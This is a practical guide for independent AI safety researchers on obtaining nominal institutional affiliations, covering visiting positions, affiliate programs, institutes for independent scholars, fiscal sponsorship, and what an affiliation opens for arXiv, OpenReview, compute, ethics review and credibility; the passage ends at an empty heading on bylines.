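# Getting a nominal institutional affiliation as an independent AI safety researcher

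## What a nominal affiliation is and why independent researchers seek one

A nominal affiliation is a recognized link between a researcher and an institution, called the host. It carries the host's name but no salary and few duties. A visiting scholar at a university may hold one, as may a paying member of an institute for independent scholars. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, most people who seek a nominal affiliation are independent researchers, meaning that no university, laboratory or research organization employs them to do their research.

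The Leiden Madtrics blog post *Independent researchers* counts anyone who conducts research without an institutional affiliation as independent. By that definition, a researcher would stop being independent on gaining an affiliation, even a nominal one. Employment is a more useful test here, because a visiting title rarely changes who pays the researcher or who picks the topic.

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a widely shared guide on the forum LessWrong, equates independent research with self-employment. The researcher lives on grants or savings and decides alone what to work on. An employer would normally supply an institution's name to put on papers, an email address that other bodies accept as evidence of affiliation, an accounts office to receive grants and deal with tax, and an ethics board to approve studies on human participants.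 Independent researchers have to find each of these elsewhere or do without. Some work independently for reasons other than freedom. Steven Byrnes, commenting under *Some advice on independent research*, explained that he had done so because he did not want to move to another city and few of his potential employers took remote staff.

### Four arrangements

A visiting position, also called courtesy, honorary or academic visitor status, is a temporary, usually unpaid university status. What visitors do varies by host. At the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, they join discussions of its litigation, research and public education, and help connect it with scholarly and other communities, according to its *Visiting Scholars and Affiliates*. Several people on its list already had a position at another university, such as Seth Lazar of the Australian National University.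 An independent researcher who seeks visiting status is asking for something universities often give to each other's staff.

In an affiliate program, a research organization selects outside researchers and supports them, sometimes with pay. PIBBSS, an initiative that applies the study of natural and social systems to AI alignment, launched one that offered a full-time salary of $5,000 a month and asked affiliates to submit quarterly reports and attend retreats. Such an arrangement involves much more than a nominal affiliation, although the title is the same.

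Institutes for independent scholars admit members and let them use the institute's name. The Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0) is a California non-profit whose Fellows pay $100 a year. They may put the institute's name on papers and proposals, and they get an email address, an entry in a public directory, a vote in its elections and access to a Discord community. Applicants must have the equivalent of at least one year of university study, intend to pursue scholarship, and attend one event. The National Coalition of Independent Scholars (NCIS) follows an older model. According to its *Membership Levels & Qualifications*, full members pay $60 a year and must show peer-reviewed work or something comparable. Associates pay $50 and must show evidence of independent research.

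Researchers with this kind of membership remain fully responsible for their work. Under RIIS 2.0's *Affiliation Agreement* (2026), members breach the code of conduct if they represent the institute as having approved, sponsored or overseen their research when it has not. The institute's mission statement, *Our Vision*, adds that it neither directs nor supervises individual research. A reader who sees the institute's name on a paper can therefore infer that the author belongs to a community of scholars and has agreed to its rules, but nothing about the paper's quality.

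A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grant money for a project that has no charity of its own. The EA Forum's *Fiscal sponsorship* entry describes it as a non-profit that offers its legal and tax-exempt status to others, typically for a fee. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the researcher signs an agreement with the charity, which receives and holds the grant, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns, and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, gives an independent technical researcher with a grant as an example of a strong candidate.

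A sponsor can give a researcher legal standing without scholarly standing. Convergence Analysis has its own research programs, and its name may mean something to readers of papers, but a charity that only administers money has no such reputation. RIIS 2.0 offers a scholarly affiliation but does not currently offer grant administration as a routine service, so someone who needs both may have to make two arrangements. Astronomy has long had "soft money" institutes that combine more of these functions. They employ researchers, administer grants, and pay for facilities and staff out of overhead, the share of a grant that a host keeps for its own costs. AstroBetter's *Ditching high overhead and running your own research institute* (2021) describes the experience of a researcher who was employed by one for most of a decade.

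### What the word "affiliate" covers

Organizations use the title "affiliate" for quite different relationships. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, lists 24 affiliates on its *Team* page, all of whom have roles elsewhere. Allan Dafoe, its founder, is at Google DeepMind, Baobao Zhang teaches at Syracuse University, and Jade Leung is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. For them, affiliation records a connection with GovAI and is hardly a substitute for an employer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) has research, faculty and doctoral student affiliates, so the title covers several ranks within one university.

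*Become a Research Affiliate*, from IBHRI, an institute outside AI safety, is unusually explicit about how little a nominal affiliation can involve. The institute's board appoints affiliates to acknowledge "some degree of association". Affiliates pay no fee, receive no salary, stipend or benefits, do not work for the institute, and have no claim to a job when the appointment ends. In the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program*, by contrast, the affiliates are companies. Members at the $150,000 and $300,000 tiers can send visiting scholars to Stanford for an additional $75,000, so this route is irrelevant to someone living on a personal grant.

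An applicant who reads that an organization "has affiliates" should find out whether it takes applications at all, and whether it pays.

| | University visiting position | Affiliate program | Institute for independent scholars | Fiscal sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name to use on papers** | Yes, on the university's terms | Usually | Yes | Depends on the sponsor |
| **Institutional email** | Depends on the university | Depends on the program | Yes at RIIS 2.0 | Depends on the sponsor |
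| **Money handling** | Not by default | Some, for example conference and compute costs at PIBBSS | Not a routine service at RIIS 2.0 | Yes; this is the purpose |
| **Pay** | Usually none | From none to a full salary | None | None of its own; it pays out the researcher's grant |
| **Colleagues** | Yes, if the visitor takes part | Yes in a supported program, few with a bare title | Other members, mostly online | Not by default |
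| **Supervision** | Usually little | From none to regular calls and reports | None | Of the spending |
| **What it asks in return** | Some participation, and sometimes a fee | From nothing to reports and retreats | Dues of $50 to $100 a year and a code of conduct | A share of the grant and a charitable purpose |

### The advice in the field's forums

The most influential account of independent alignment work, by Wentworth, presents freedom from institutions as the attraction of the job and does not recommend an affiliation. He was 29, set his own agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He published most of his work on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. A grant application took him about a day, and the answer usually came within a month.

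Wentworth argues for independent research on the grounds that alignment is "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on the right way to frame its problems, let alone on the answers. Finding the right framing is then a central part of the work, and people committed to the agenda of an existing organization or a senior researcher are poorly placed to do it compared with outsiders who bring knowledge from another discipline. A researcher with an unfamiliar approach also has to write a great deal to explain its assumptions and strategy to people who do not share them.

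Wentworth also thought that an impressive name would do little for a grant application. In his guide, he describes the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individuals, as the best source of money for such work, and warns that it would disapprove of attempts to seem prestigious. Summarizing the view of one of the fund's managers, he wrote that applicants usually succeeded by showing a real understanding of the problem in the application, having a reference from someone the managers trusted, or having public writing that showed the same understanding. An applicant can do any of these without a host institution. Wentworth offered all this as speculation that the fund had not endorsed, and it describes only one funder in 2021.

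His argument is strongest against supervision and academic routine, and a nominal affiliation involves little of either. A researcher can pay dues to an institute, print its name on a paper and still choose every problem alone. His argument also doesn't settle who should do the accounts. Some readers of the guide disagreed with it. One argued that people who work alone take longer to produce good research, and advised finding a capable supervisor, even outside AI safety. This supports having a working connection with colleagues, which a nominal affiliation alone does not provide.

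In the comments, a reader asked Wentworth what benefits an independent researcher should expect from joining an institute. Wentworth replied that no such institute existed, then remembered the Ronin Institute, which as he understood it offered an official-sounding name and a circle of fellow researchers. The reader mentioned Theiss Research, from which he expected grant administration and virtual infrastructure. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher in France, described the practical benefits of receiving his funding through a non-profit, which handled his taxes and declarations. It also gave him a real employment contract, which helped with renting a flat, getting a loan and paying into unemployment insurance, all of which are hard for the self-employed in France.

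The institute that Wentworth half-remembered, the original Ronin Institute, was a New Jersey non-profit founded in 2012. It dissolved in September 2024, and former members can no longer list it as a current affiliation. RIIS 2.0 bought its web domain but is a separate legal entity, incorporated in April 2025, and former members have to apply again. Anyone following an old forum recommendation should check that the host still exists and still offers what the comment describes.

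In 2022, someone considering a few months of independent alignment research asked on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, how to get the resources a university usually provides. Most answers were ways to do without a university. To get papers, people suggested writing to the authors, using Unpaywall, a browser extension that finds legal free copies, or using Sci-Hub, which distributes articles without the publishers' permission. For conferences, equipment and computing power, they suggested adding the cost to a grant application. One respondent raised the idea of an affiliation that would give access to an institution's servers, but expected that it would often be hard to get. As a smaller problem, the same respondent noted that a private person who receives a grant in one tax year and spends it in the next may owe tax on it, and in some countries cannot deduct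 the expenses at all. An honorary title cannot help with this tax problem, though a fiscal sponsor may be able to.

A later proposal on the same forum addressed both needs. Catalyze, a project then being planned to support independent alignment researchers, suggested using fiscal sponsorship to hire funded researchers as "employees". The sponsor would handle administrative tasks, and the researchers would build better career capital because they could name an organization. When an independent researcher asked what obligations the employment would bring, Catalyze replied that it should place no constraints on the research, and that an affiliation probably sounded better than independence, especially outside effective altruist circles. Catalyze was promoting its own plan when it made this prediction, and it did not mention the sponsor's duty to ensure that the money serves a charitable purpose.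 Convergence Analysis, for example, sponsors work only if it advances AI safety, AI governance or the reduction of existential risk, so a researcher whose interests moved far from those subjects could lose its sponsorship.

### The same problem in other fields

Independent scholars in other fields have fewer of the workarounds available in AI safety. Charlotte Fawcett's *Invisible academics and the challenges of being an independent scholar* (2026), published in July by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, describes a broad group that includes museum curators, field archaeologists and university support staff. They lack access to laboratories, paywalled articles and research funding, as well as the credibility of an institution. Fawcett needed an institutional login to read the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of an academic. Scholars who work with human participants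 may also struggle to get ethics approval, which can limit where they publish.

Fawcett proposes a body that independent scholars could affiliate with, which would give them rights and responsibilities equal to those of university staff. The idea is modeled on a British running club for people who train alone and on the Refugee Olympic Team. In a comment on the article, John Milliken argued that universities both employ academics and legitimize academic activity, and that a scholar who loses the job should not automatically lose the legitimacy. He counted an institutional email address among the things that increasingly signal credibility.

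RIIS 2.0 and NCIS already provide, for the price of a few books, some of what such a body would offer, but not the expensive services. RIIS 2.0 has no ethics board or library access, and explains that database and journal subscriptions cost far more than many small institutions can afford. Margot Finn, another commenter, pointed to the British Academy's Early Career Researcher Network, which has more than 9,500 members and offers training and funding regardless of employment status. It serves UK-based researchers in the arts, humanities and social sciences within ten years of their doctorate, which leaves out most technical AI safety researchers.

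## What an affiliation opens: arXiv, compute, ethics review and credibility

An institutional email address is less useful to a researcher than it was a year ago. In late 2026, an independent researcher without one can still post papers on arXiv and submit to the main machine learning conferences, though with more steps and some delay. An affiliation matters most for getting public computing time in the United States, because one of the main programs accepts applications only from people at an institution.

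### Posting on arXiv

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It holds more than three million of them, and much machine learning research appears there first. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is suitable, but they do not referee it. Before submitting to a subject area for the first time, an author also needs an endorsement, which arXiv treats as evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community. Some accounts receive one automatically. Everyone else has to ask an established arXiv author in the area to vouch for them.

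Until January 21, 2026, an email address at a recognized university or research institution was usually enough for automatic endorsement on arXiv, so a courtesy title that came with such an address usually met the requirement. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026), but people who have already posted in the same section do not. The late Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. He said AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions.

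*Math Endorsement*, arXiv's instructions for mathematicians, describes what remains of automatic endorsement. A researcher may qualify if they have an institutional email address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. They claim ownership by registering on arXiv as one of the paper's authors, either with the paper's password or by a request to arXiv.

It is less clear that every other area works this way. The January change covers first-time submitters across arXiv, and its exemption for people who have already posted in a section broadly matches the mathematics rule. But in April 2026 arXiv still promised in its general guidance that authors from known institutions would be endorsed automatically in most cases, which contradicts the new rule. For computer science, where most technical AI safety papers go, it is safest to assume that both conditions apply. Authors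 can find out whether they need an endorsement by starting a submission and choosing a category, since arXiv will then ask for one if needed.

A visiting scholar who has a university email address but has never been an author on arXiv now needs a personal endorsement, just like a researcher with no host. In 2025 the address would probably have been enough.

A second researcher co-wrote a paper during a training program, and a colleague submitted it. She now works alone and uses a personal email address. Under the mathematics rule she can claim the paper, but she must add an institutional address to qualify automatically. A nominal affiliation helps most in this case, if arXiv accepts the host's domain as institutional. Without an affiliation, she can ask for a personal endorsement, perhaps from a co-author. If she had submitted the earlier paper herself, the exemption for previous submitters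 should cover her in that section, although the mathematics instructions tell even submitting authors to get an institutional address.

A third researcher, who has both an institutional address and a claimed paper, may get the endorsement automatically. A paper in one area does not necessarily count in another, so someone whose earlier work is in physics will probably need a new endorsement for computer science.

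An independent researcher can also get around this problem by having a co-author who already has an endorsement submit a joint paper. The researcher can then claim the paper and count it toward a later solo submission.

### Asking for an endorsement

The procedure for a personal endorsement is the same with or without a host:

1. Start a new submission and choose the category. arXiv sends an email with a link to pass on to a prospective endorser.
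2. Find recent arXiv papers on the same subject, starting with those that the draft cites.
3. At the bottom of each paper's abstract page, follow the link "Which of these authors are endorsers?" The submitter's email address is on the abstract page, under "Submission history".
4. Write to a suitable person and forward the request email, ideally with the draft or a link to a scholarly profile.

An applicant needs only one positive endorsement to submit to an arXiv category. arXiv considers it inappropriate to write to many potential endorsers at once or to ask the same person repeatedly. Endorsers must have posted enough papers in the area between three months and five years ago, with the required number varying by subject. arXiv recommends asking someone who knows both the applicant and the topic. An endorser who doesn't know the applicant should see the paper, but only has to check that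 it suits the subject area and that the applicant knows the basic facts of the field.

arXiv does not find endorsers for people. In January 2026 an independent researcher with a disability asked its support staff for an accommodation. They replied that they could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site already shows.

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, receives many requests for arXiv endorsement from strangers and has published the three checks he applies. Applicants must send a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge, so that he can tell a real person from a bot. They must also send a complete draft, which he skims to see whether it is a genuine contribution that belongs on arXiv. He then runs the draft through an automated AI review for basic soundness, clarity and fit with the subject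 area. Applicants must pass all three checks, none of which concerns an employer or host. An independent researcher with a finished paper can meet these conditions, though other endorsers may help only people they know.

An endorsed author's paper still has to pass moderation. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained that an established author's next paper usually passes, while new authors get a closer look. The moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. Affiliation with a little-known institution won't make a new author familiar to moderators, but a few earlier papers can.

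The moderators also have more to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. These limits apply to all submitters, so an affiliation does not raise them.

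Authors should not overstate a connection to an institution to look established. arXiv can immediately and permanently suspend those who misrepresent an affiliation. Its policy, *Identity and Affiliation*, states that a claimed affiliation should be current in the conventional sense, and gives physical presence, funding and an email address as examples. A nominal affiliate with a working email address from the host appears to meet this standard, but a researcher whose visiting post has ended does not and should update their arXiv account.

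### Surveys and position papers

The arXiv rule most likely to obstruct conceptual alignment research applies regardless of the author's affiliation. Since October 2025, the computer science section has considered survey articles, which summarize existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must include documentation of the review, or arXiv will probably reject the paper. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month because language models had made them easy to produce, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

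arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule. In the past it had accepted some papers of both kinds when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. That discretion favored people with a reputation, and an unknown researcher with a new visiting title would have gained little from it.

Much alignment work argues about how to frame a problem. An arXiv moderator may well see a paper that argues for a new framing without a theorem or an experiment as a position paper. Its author can first submit it to a peer-reviewed venue. ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, have both run tracks for position papers. Acceptance at a workshop, where many safety researchers publish first, is generally not enough for arXiv. The author can also post the argument on LessWrong or a personal website, or develop it until it yields a formal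 or experimental result and submit that as an ordinary research article.

### Submitting to conferences

Many machine learning conferences handle submissions and reviews through the website OpenReview, and authors need a profile there. An affiliation is helpful but not required. According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, a profile is activated immediately if the author registers with an email address at an institution on OpenReview's list, but activation can take up to two weeks with an address from a public service such as Gmail. An independent researcher who registers a few days before a conference deadline may therefore miss it.

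OpenReview lets people give "Independent Researcher" as their current position. But according to the instructions in *I am an Independent Researcher, how do I sign up?*, OpenReview rejects the profile and asks for another institution if this is the only entry in the applicant's career and education history. The applicant can add a former employer or a university where they studied, as long as they don't list it as current.

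For applicants without an institutional address, the best way to speed up approval of an OpenReview profile is to complete all of it and link to a homepage that shows their email address and career details, according to *Expediting Profile Activation*. The homepage can be a personal site, Google Scholar profile or GitHub page. Someone who obtains a host's address while waiting should add it to the pending profile, because registering twice often causes errors. A small host's address brings no immediate advantage if the host isn't on OpenReview's list yet, but OpenReview regularly adds institutions.

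### Computing power and model access

Experiments on large models need GPUs, specialized processors that are expensive to buy or rent. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, a US government program, gives researchers time on such hardware. According to *NAIRR Program*, from the ALCF, a computing center at Argonne National Laboratory, the call for proposals is open to US-based researchers and educators from US-based institutions, including universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, adds that applicants must give an institutional email address, so an individual with a Gmail account and a personal grant does not qualify.

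A nominal affiliation might be enough. A Fellow of RIIS 2.0 who lives in the United States has an email address at a US non-profit, which fits the wording of the call. But NAIRR's reviewers might not regard a paying member as a researcher "from" that institution, and the individual computing resources can have their own eligibility rules, so it would be sensible to ask the program before joining an institute for this purpose. Successful projects receive twelve months of access, and applicants who apply by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of that month. The call opened in May 2024 and lasts until the pilot ends or its resources run out, so applicants should check that it is still open.

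ACCESS, which allocates time on US academic computing systems, has a looser basic rule. A project leader must be a US-based researcher or educator at graduate-student level or higher, and can work in any field with funding from any source. This wording does not mention an institution, but special rules apply in some situations and are worth checking before writing a proposal. ACCESS reviews larger requests more closely.

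The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, has run a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs that outside researchers could use for free. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes it as a response to the high cost of safety research outside industry. According to *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, applications were closed in April 2025, and limited capacity meant the cluster was primarily for professors, though others could apply when applications were open. A visiting title does not make someone a professor, so collaborating with one is a more promising route.

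OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programs that give outside researchers free credits for querying their models. The terms change often, so it helps to read the current ones before seeking a host in order to apply. Credits are useful for testing how a model behaves, but studying its internal workings requires access to its weights and hardware to run it on.

### Ethics review

Some AI safety studies involve human participants. A researcher might pay people to judge debates between models, measure whether a chatbot changes people's opinions, or survey them about AI. At a university, an ethics committee would assess the risks to participants, how they consent and what happens to their data. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). US federal rules require such review mainly for research that the government conducts or funds and for studies of certain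 medical products. A privately funded survey may fall outside those rules, but a journal or conference may still ask whether a board approved it.

An affiliation helps with ethics review only if the host has an ethics board and lets affiliates use it. RIIS 2.0 has no board. Universities have them, but often allow only their own staff to lead a study, so a visiting scholar may need a faculty member to take responsibility for it. Before accepting a visiting position to get ethics review, a researcher should ask the ethics office, not just the department, whether visitors can submit a protocol.

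The simplest alternative is often to work with a co-author at a university whose board can review the project. The co-author has to take a real part in the research, and the board may need a separate agreement to cover an outside collaborator. An independent researcher can also pay a commercial review board, which assesses studies for organizations without their own board. In either case, the review has to happen before recruitment starts, because boards do not normally approve studies retroactively. Researchers should also let the board decide whether a low-risk study is exempt from full review.

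### Credibility with reviewers

There is good evidence that a prestigious affiliation influences reviewers. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin published an experiment on submissions to that year's Web Search and Data Mining conference, a selective computer science meeting. They assigned each paper to two single-blind reviewers, who could see the authors' names and affiliations, and two double-blind reviewers, who could not. Both groups judged the same papers, so differences in the quality of papers from different institutions could not explain a gap between their verdicts.

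Knowing who wrote a paper multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend it by 1.58 if it came from a top university, 1.63 if it had a famous author and 2.10 if it came from a top company. A paper with a 50% chance of a positive recommendation from a double-blind reviewer would therefore have about a 61% chance with a single-blind reviewer if it came from a top university, and about 68% if it came from a top company.

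AI reviewers may have the same bias. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked language models to evaluate economics papers under different author names and institutions, and the models tended to favor prominent institutions. This bias could also affect a check like the one Monperrus runs, since an automated reviewer that receives the whole PDF can see the affiliation on its first page.

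These results are weak evidence of what an independent researcher would gain from a nominal affiliation. Both experiments measured the advantage of being at a famous institution, and neither compared "independent researcher" with the name of an institute the reviewer had never heard of. An unfamiliar name might reassure a reader that the author belongs to some scholarly community, or it might make no difference. It could count against the author if the reader looks it up and finds that anyone with modest qualifications can join for a fee. A visiting position at a well-known university is closer to what the experiments tested, though a reader who notices the word "visiting" may discount it.

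The large machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, use double-blind review, so reviewers should not see an author's affiliation. It is visible to arXiv readers, possible collaborators who receive an email from the author, journalists and officials. The 2017 experiment did not include any of these groups.

### Standing outside the field

AI safety researchers disagree about whether they need recognition from outside their own community, and how much these benefits matter depends partly on the answer. Jan Brauner's *Your posts should be on arXiv* (2022) urged people who write substantial forum posts to turn them into papers, so that machine learning researchers could find and cite them. Supporters of this view point out that safety research has to reach the engineers who build AI systems, few of whom follow specialist forums. Outside reviewers may also notice mistakes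 that a small group with shared assumptions would miss.

Wentworth, by contrast, argues for independent research. Reviewers from established disciplines may judge preparadigmatic work by standards that do not fit it, and adapting a paper to their expectations takes time away from the research.

The two positions conflict less once the intended readers are clear. A new argument about the foundations of alignment may need scrutiny from a dozen specialists, most of whom will see it on a forum. Engineers will want experiments and code before they are persuaded by a method for detecting deception in a commercial model, and a regulator will ask who produced the evidence. The regulator is the most likely of these readers to care about a host's name. Even then, an unknown author probably gains more from Brauner's remedy, a paper that outsiders can find and check, than from the name of an unfamiliar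 institute.

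## Finding a host: affiliate programs, universities and research institutes

The difficulty of finding a host depends mostly on how much the host would have to provide. Institutes for independent scholars have modest entry requirements and charge a small fee. A university usually wants one of its academics to vouch for a visitor, and an affiliate program that pays a salary selects applicants much as an employer would.

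### The PIBBSS affiliate program

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), began its affiliate program in January 2024. At launch, it expected to hire two to six people over six months. Each would start with a six-month term at $5,000 a month, which could be extended to twelve months after a review. Affiliates could work part-time, and PIBBSS could also support people who wanted to keep an existing research position.

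Applicants filled in a form, and most of those who got further had one or more interviews about their research. PIBBSS sometimes also contacted references or set a task of two to five hours. It wanted people who could direct their own work, understood AI risk well and had a promising line of research. Applicants also had to show that the program would give them benefits they could not get without it. A researcher who already has money, colleagues and computing power, and only wants an affiliation to list on papers, would have a weak case for that.

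The quarterly reports and retreats were light obligations for a salaried post. In return, affiliates could expect help with conference and computing costs, office space if they needed it, and a call about every two weeks with someone assigned to support them.

Places were scarce because each one was expensive. While choosing its first group of about four to six affiliates, PIBBSS wrote that it wanted to make at least two more offers but lacked the funding. It estimated that another affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, including $30,000 in salary at the advertised rate. In a later appeal for donations, PIBBSS gave a rough figure of $50,000 and said that, as of January 2025, it would spend unrestricted money on more summer fellowship places before adding affiliates. The monthly stipend has since risen to between $6,000 and $10,000, or $36,000 to $60,000 over six months before other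 costs.

Applicants also face strong competition. PIBBSS described its researchers as ranging from people halfway through a doctorate to professors. One affiliate, Fernando Rosas, had more than 125 peer-reviewed articles and held posts at three British universities. The program does welcome unusual backgrounds. Its more recent terms no longer require experience in AI safety, only deep expertise in another relevant area and a commitment to learning about the risks.

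According to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program*, the organization was not actively enrolling new affiliates in March 2026, but it accepted general applications from people who wanted to be considered when it expanded. Applicants should check whether this has changed before preparing a detailed proposal. For 2026 PrincInt advertised a three-month summer fellowship in London, paying $4,000 a month plus housing support. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. Both deadlines fell in January, so anyone interested in a fellowship for summer 2027 should look for a call for applications now.

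A researcher whose work is purely mathematical may fit better somewhere other than PIBBSS. PIBBSS has said it places more value on experiments with current models than several theoretical groups do, including the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems. ARC is therefore a reasonable place for a theoretical researcher to ask about visiting, including whether it is taking visitors, for how long, and whether it pays them. A small research group that gives a visitor its time will probably judge the visitor's work closely, so this is unlikely to be an easy way to get a title.

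### Visiting positions at universities

Visiting researchers usually get a university affiliation through an academic who works on a related subject. The Institute for Global Sustainability (IGS) at Boston University, for example, requires them to find an affiliated faculty member to serve as mentor or collaborator. IGS also asks for a letter of recommendation from a colleague or supervisor at the visitor's home institution. Visitors arrange their own funding for travel, housing and other expenses. A home institution that supports the visit pays IGS a desk fee of $1,000 a month.

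These rules suit a professor on sabbatical, whose university can supply the letter and pay the fee. An independent researcher would have to ask whether a former supervisor or co-author could write the letter, and whether the institute charges people who fund themselves. At the same rate, a six-month visit would cost $6,000, sixty times the annual dues at RIIS 2.0. A researcher who expects such a fee should include it in a grant application before agreeing to the visit.

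Some university institutes offer an unpaid title and charge no desk fee. The Baldacci Institute's *Become an Affiliate* describes one such title at Virginia Commonwealth University. Affiliated scholars receive no stipend, but they gain an affiliation with the university and can use the institute's lab for research, present unfinished work and attend workshops. They need demonstrated expertise in a subject such as democracy, pluralism or community empowerment. A researcher who studies how AI affects elections might qualify, but one who studies how language models work internally would have little to offer the institute.

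In Britain, as in the United States, an applicant normally needs an academic to host them and a department to approve the appointment. Fees and what visitors may use can differ between departments of the same university, so it is best to ask the department's administrator for the current terms.

A first message to a possible host should be short enough to read in a couple of minutes. It should explain the project, how it connects to the academic's recent work, and what the researcher hopes to do with the group. It should also give the proposed dates and say who is paying, because many academics will assume that a stranger asking to visit wants a salary. A CV and one finished piece of writing are enough as attachments. The researcher can wait until the academic is interested before asking for an email address or library access, but should then ask openly, since the academic may need to justify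 the appointment to the department.

After the academic agrees, the department will usually want a formal application, and the researcher should ask it to confirm the following in writing:

- the exact title and the dates on which it begins and ends
- any fee, and who pays it
- whether the post includes a university email address
- whether library access works from home, or only on the university's own computers
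- who owns papers, code and data that the visitor produces

Library access is worth checking because publishers' licenses often limit remote reading to students and staff. A visitor may have a library card but still be unable to open a paywalled article at home.

### Visas

A researcher who will work in person in another country should settle the visa before booking travel or paying a fee. In the United States, visiting scholars commonly use the J-1 exchange visa. Before applying, the scholar needs a form from an approved sponsor, often the university itself, which will ask for proof of sufficient funds and health insurance. A grant agreement can help show sufficient funds, but a university may have its own minimum income for visitors.

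Britain allows some research on an ordinary short visit. Its longer visitor permission for academics has required a current post at an academic institution overseas. Independent researchers don't have one, so they may need a sponsored work visa for a longer stay. Citizens of some countries may also need security clearance to do research in sensitive technical subjects, which can include AI. The host's international office should confirm the current rules for the researcher's nationality, since the professor hosting the visit may never have dealt with them.

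Taking part online from home usually avoids the visa problem. Some universities do not give titles to people who never come to campus, so it is worth asking about this early.

### Institutes for independent scholars

Applicants to RIIS 2.0, the institute whose Fellows pay $100 a year, join its mailing list to hear when applications open, attend at least one event, and submit a form on which they must disclose any use of AI beyond help with language or grammar. At least two members of a working group review each application and make a recommendation to the governing council. RIIS 2.0 aims to decide within about 60 days and sends an invoice only after approval. Electronic payments can take another four or five business days to clear. Someone who needs the affiliation for a conference deadline or a grant application should therefore start about three months ahead.

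Volunteers run the institute, which has no paid administrative staff. This keeps dues low, and people in low- and middle-income countries can request a discount. However, nobody is employed to rush an application or fix an email account before a deadline. Fellows may also hold positions elsewhere, so a researcher can join now and still seek a university visit later.

Anyone searching for the institute may want to check the address carefully, because a separate website whose name differs only by a hyphen also accepts membership requests. A message to its associated mailing list, *Welcome New Ronin Scholars*, reported that several requests to the site were still waiting. Joining that group does not make someone a Fellow of RIIS 2.0.

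The Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE) promotes open and transparent research, which includes sharing data and materials where possible, and expects affiliates to follow its code of research conduct. It would suit someone who publishes experiments with their code and data, but a researcher whose results might be dangerous to release should discuss that before joining. In the past, IGDORE could receive grants from some European funders on behalf of its researchers.

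IGDORE's leadership may have changed since older recommendations appeared. Di Maio (2025) wrote in a mailing-list message, *And what is happening at IGDORE?*, that the founder had stepped down from the board and another director had also left. This is one person's account and does not show that the institute has stopped working, but it is a good reason for an applicant to ask who now runs IGDORE, whether it is admitting people and what it charges.

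Theiss Research suits someone who already has a grant to administer better than someone who only needs an affiliation. An applicant should ask whether it will accept their funder, what share of the grant it keeps, and whether it gives a title or an email address to people without a grant.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, offers membership in its *AI Existential Safety Community*, which does not include a post. Professors and other researchers working on the subject can apply. According to FLI, members get a public profile, invitations to events and the right to apply for travel support. Faculty members can also receive funding for graduate students and postdocs through a fellowship program. FLI was still inviting researchers to apply in April 2026.

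The profile and events could help an independent researcher meet a future collaborator or university host. FLI does not list an email address, a job title or grant administration among the benefits. A member can mention the community in a biography, but should not list FLI on a paper as if it were their employer.

### What a researcher owes the host

The agreement with a host can affect a researcher's work long after the affiliation ends, and its intellectual property terms are the most important to check. Members of RIIS 2.0 keep all rights to their work by default, although the institute may ask for a non-exclusive license to material they submit to its official platforms. Universities often ask visitors to sign a broader agreement, especially if they will use university money, equipment or confidential information. A researcher who plans to release code freely, or whose funder requires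 it, should make sure the host cannot later claim ownership of the code.

Hosts that provide only an affiliation rarely have a reason to require approval of papers before publication, but a company or laboratory that gives a visitor access to unreleased models or private data may well require it. This can be a serious problem for safety research, because the most useful result might be one that embarrasses the host. The researcher should find out who reviews drafts, how long the reviewers have, and whether they can block publication or only remove confidential details.

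An affiliation also links the reputations of the researcher and the host. The RIIS 2.0 agreement makes members responsible for upholding the institute's reputation wherever they are associated with it. The council can end an affiliation for conduct that harms the institute's mission, without refunding dues already paid. A researcher may also have to explain a link to a host that has closed or lost credibility.

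Researchers normally lose their institutional email address when the affiliation ends. RIIS 2.0 members lose access to its services when they leave. According to RIIS 2.0, the original Ronin Institute gave up or shut down its email, website hosting and Slack workspace when it dissolved. Researchers should add a personal address to their arXiv, OpenReview and code-hosting accounts while the institutional one still works. Including a link to a personal homepage on their papers will let readers contact them after the email address stops working.

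### Writing an accurate byline

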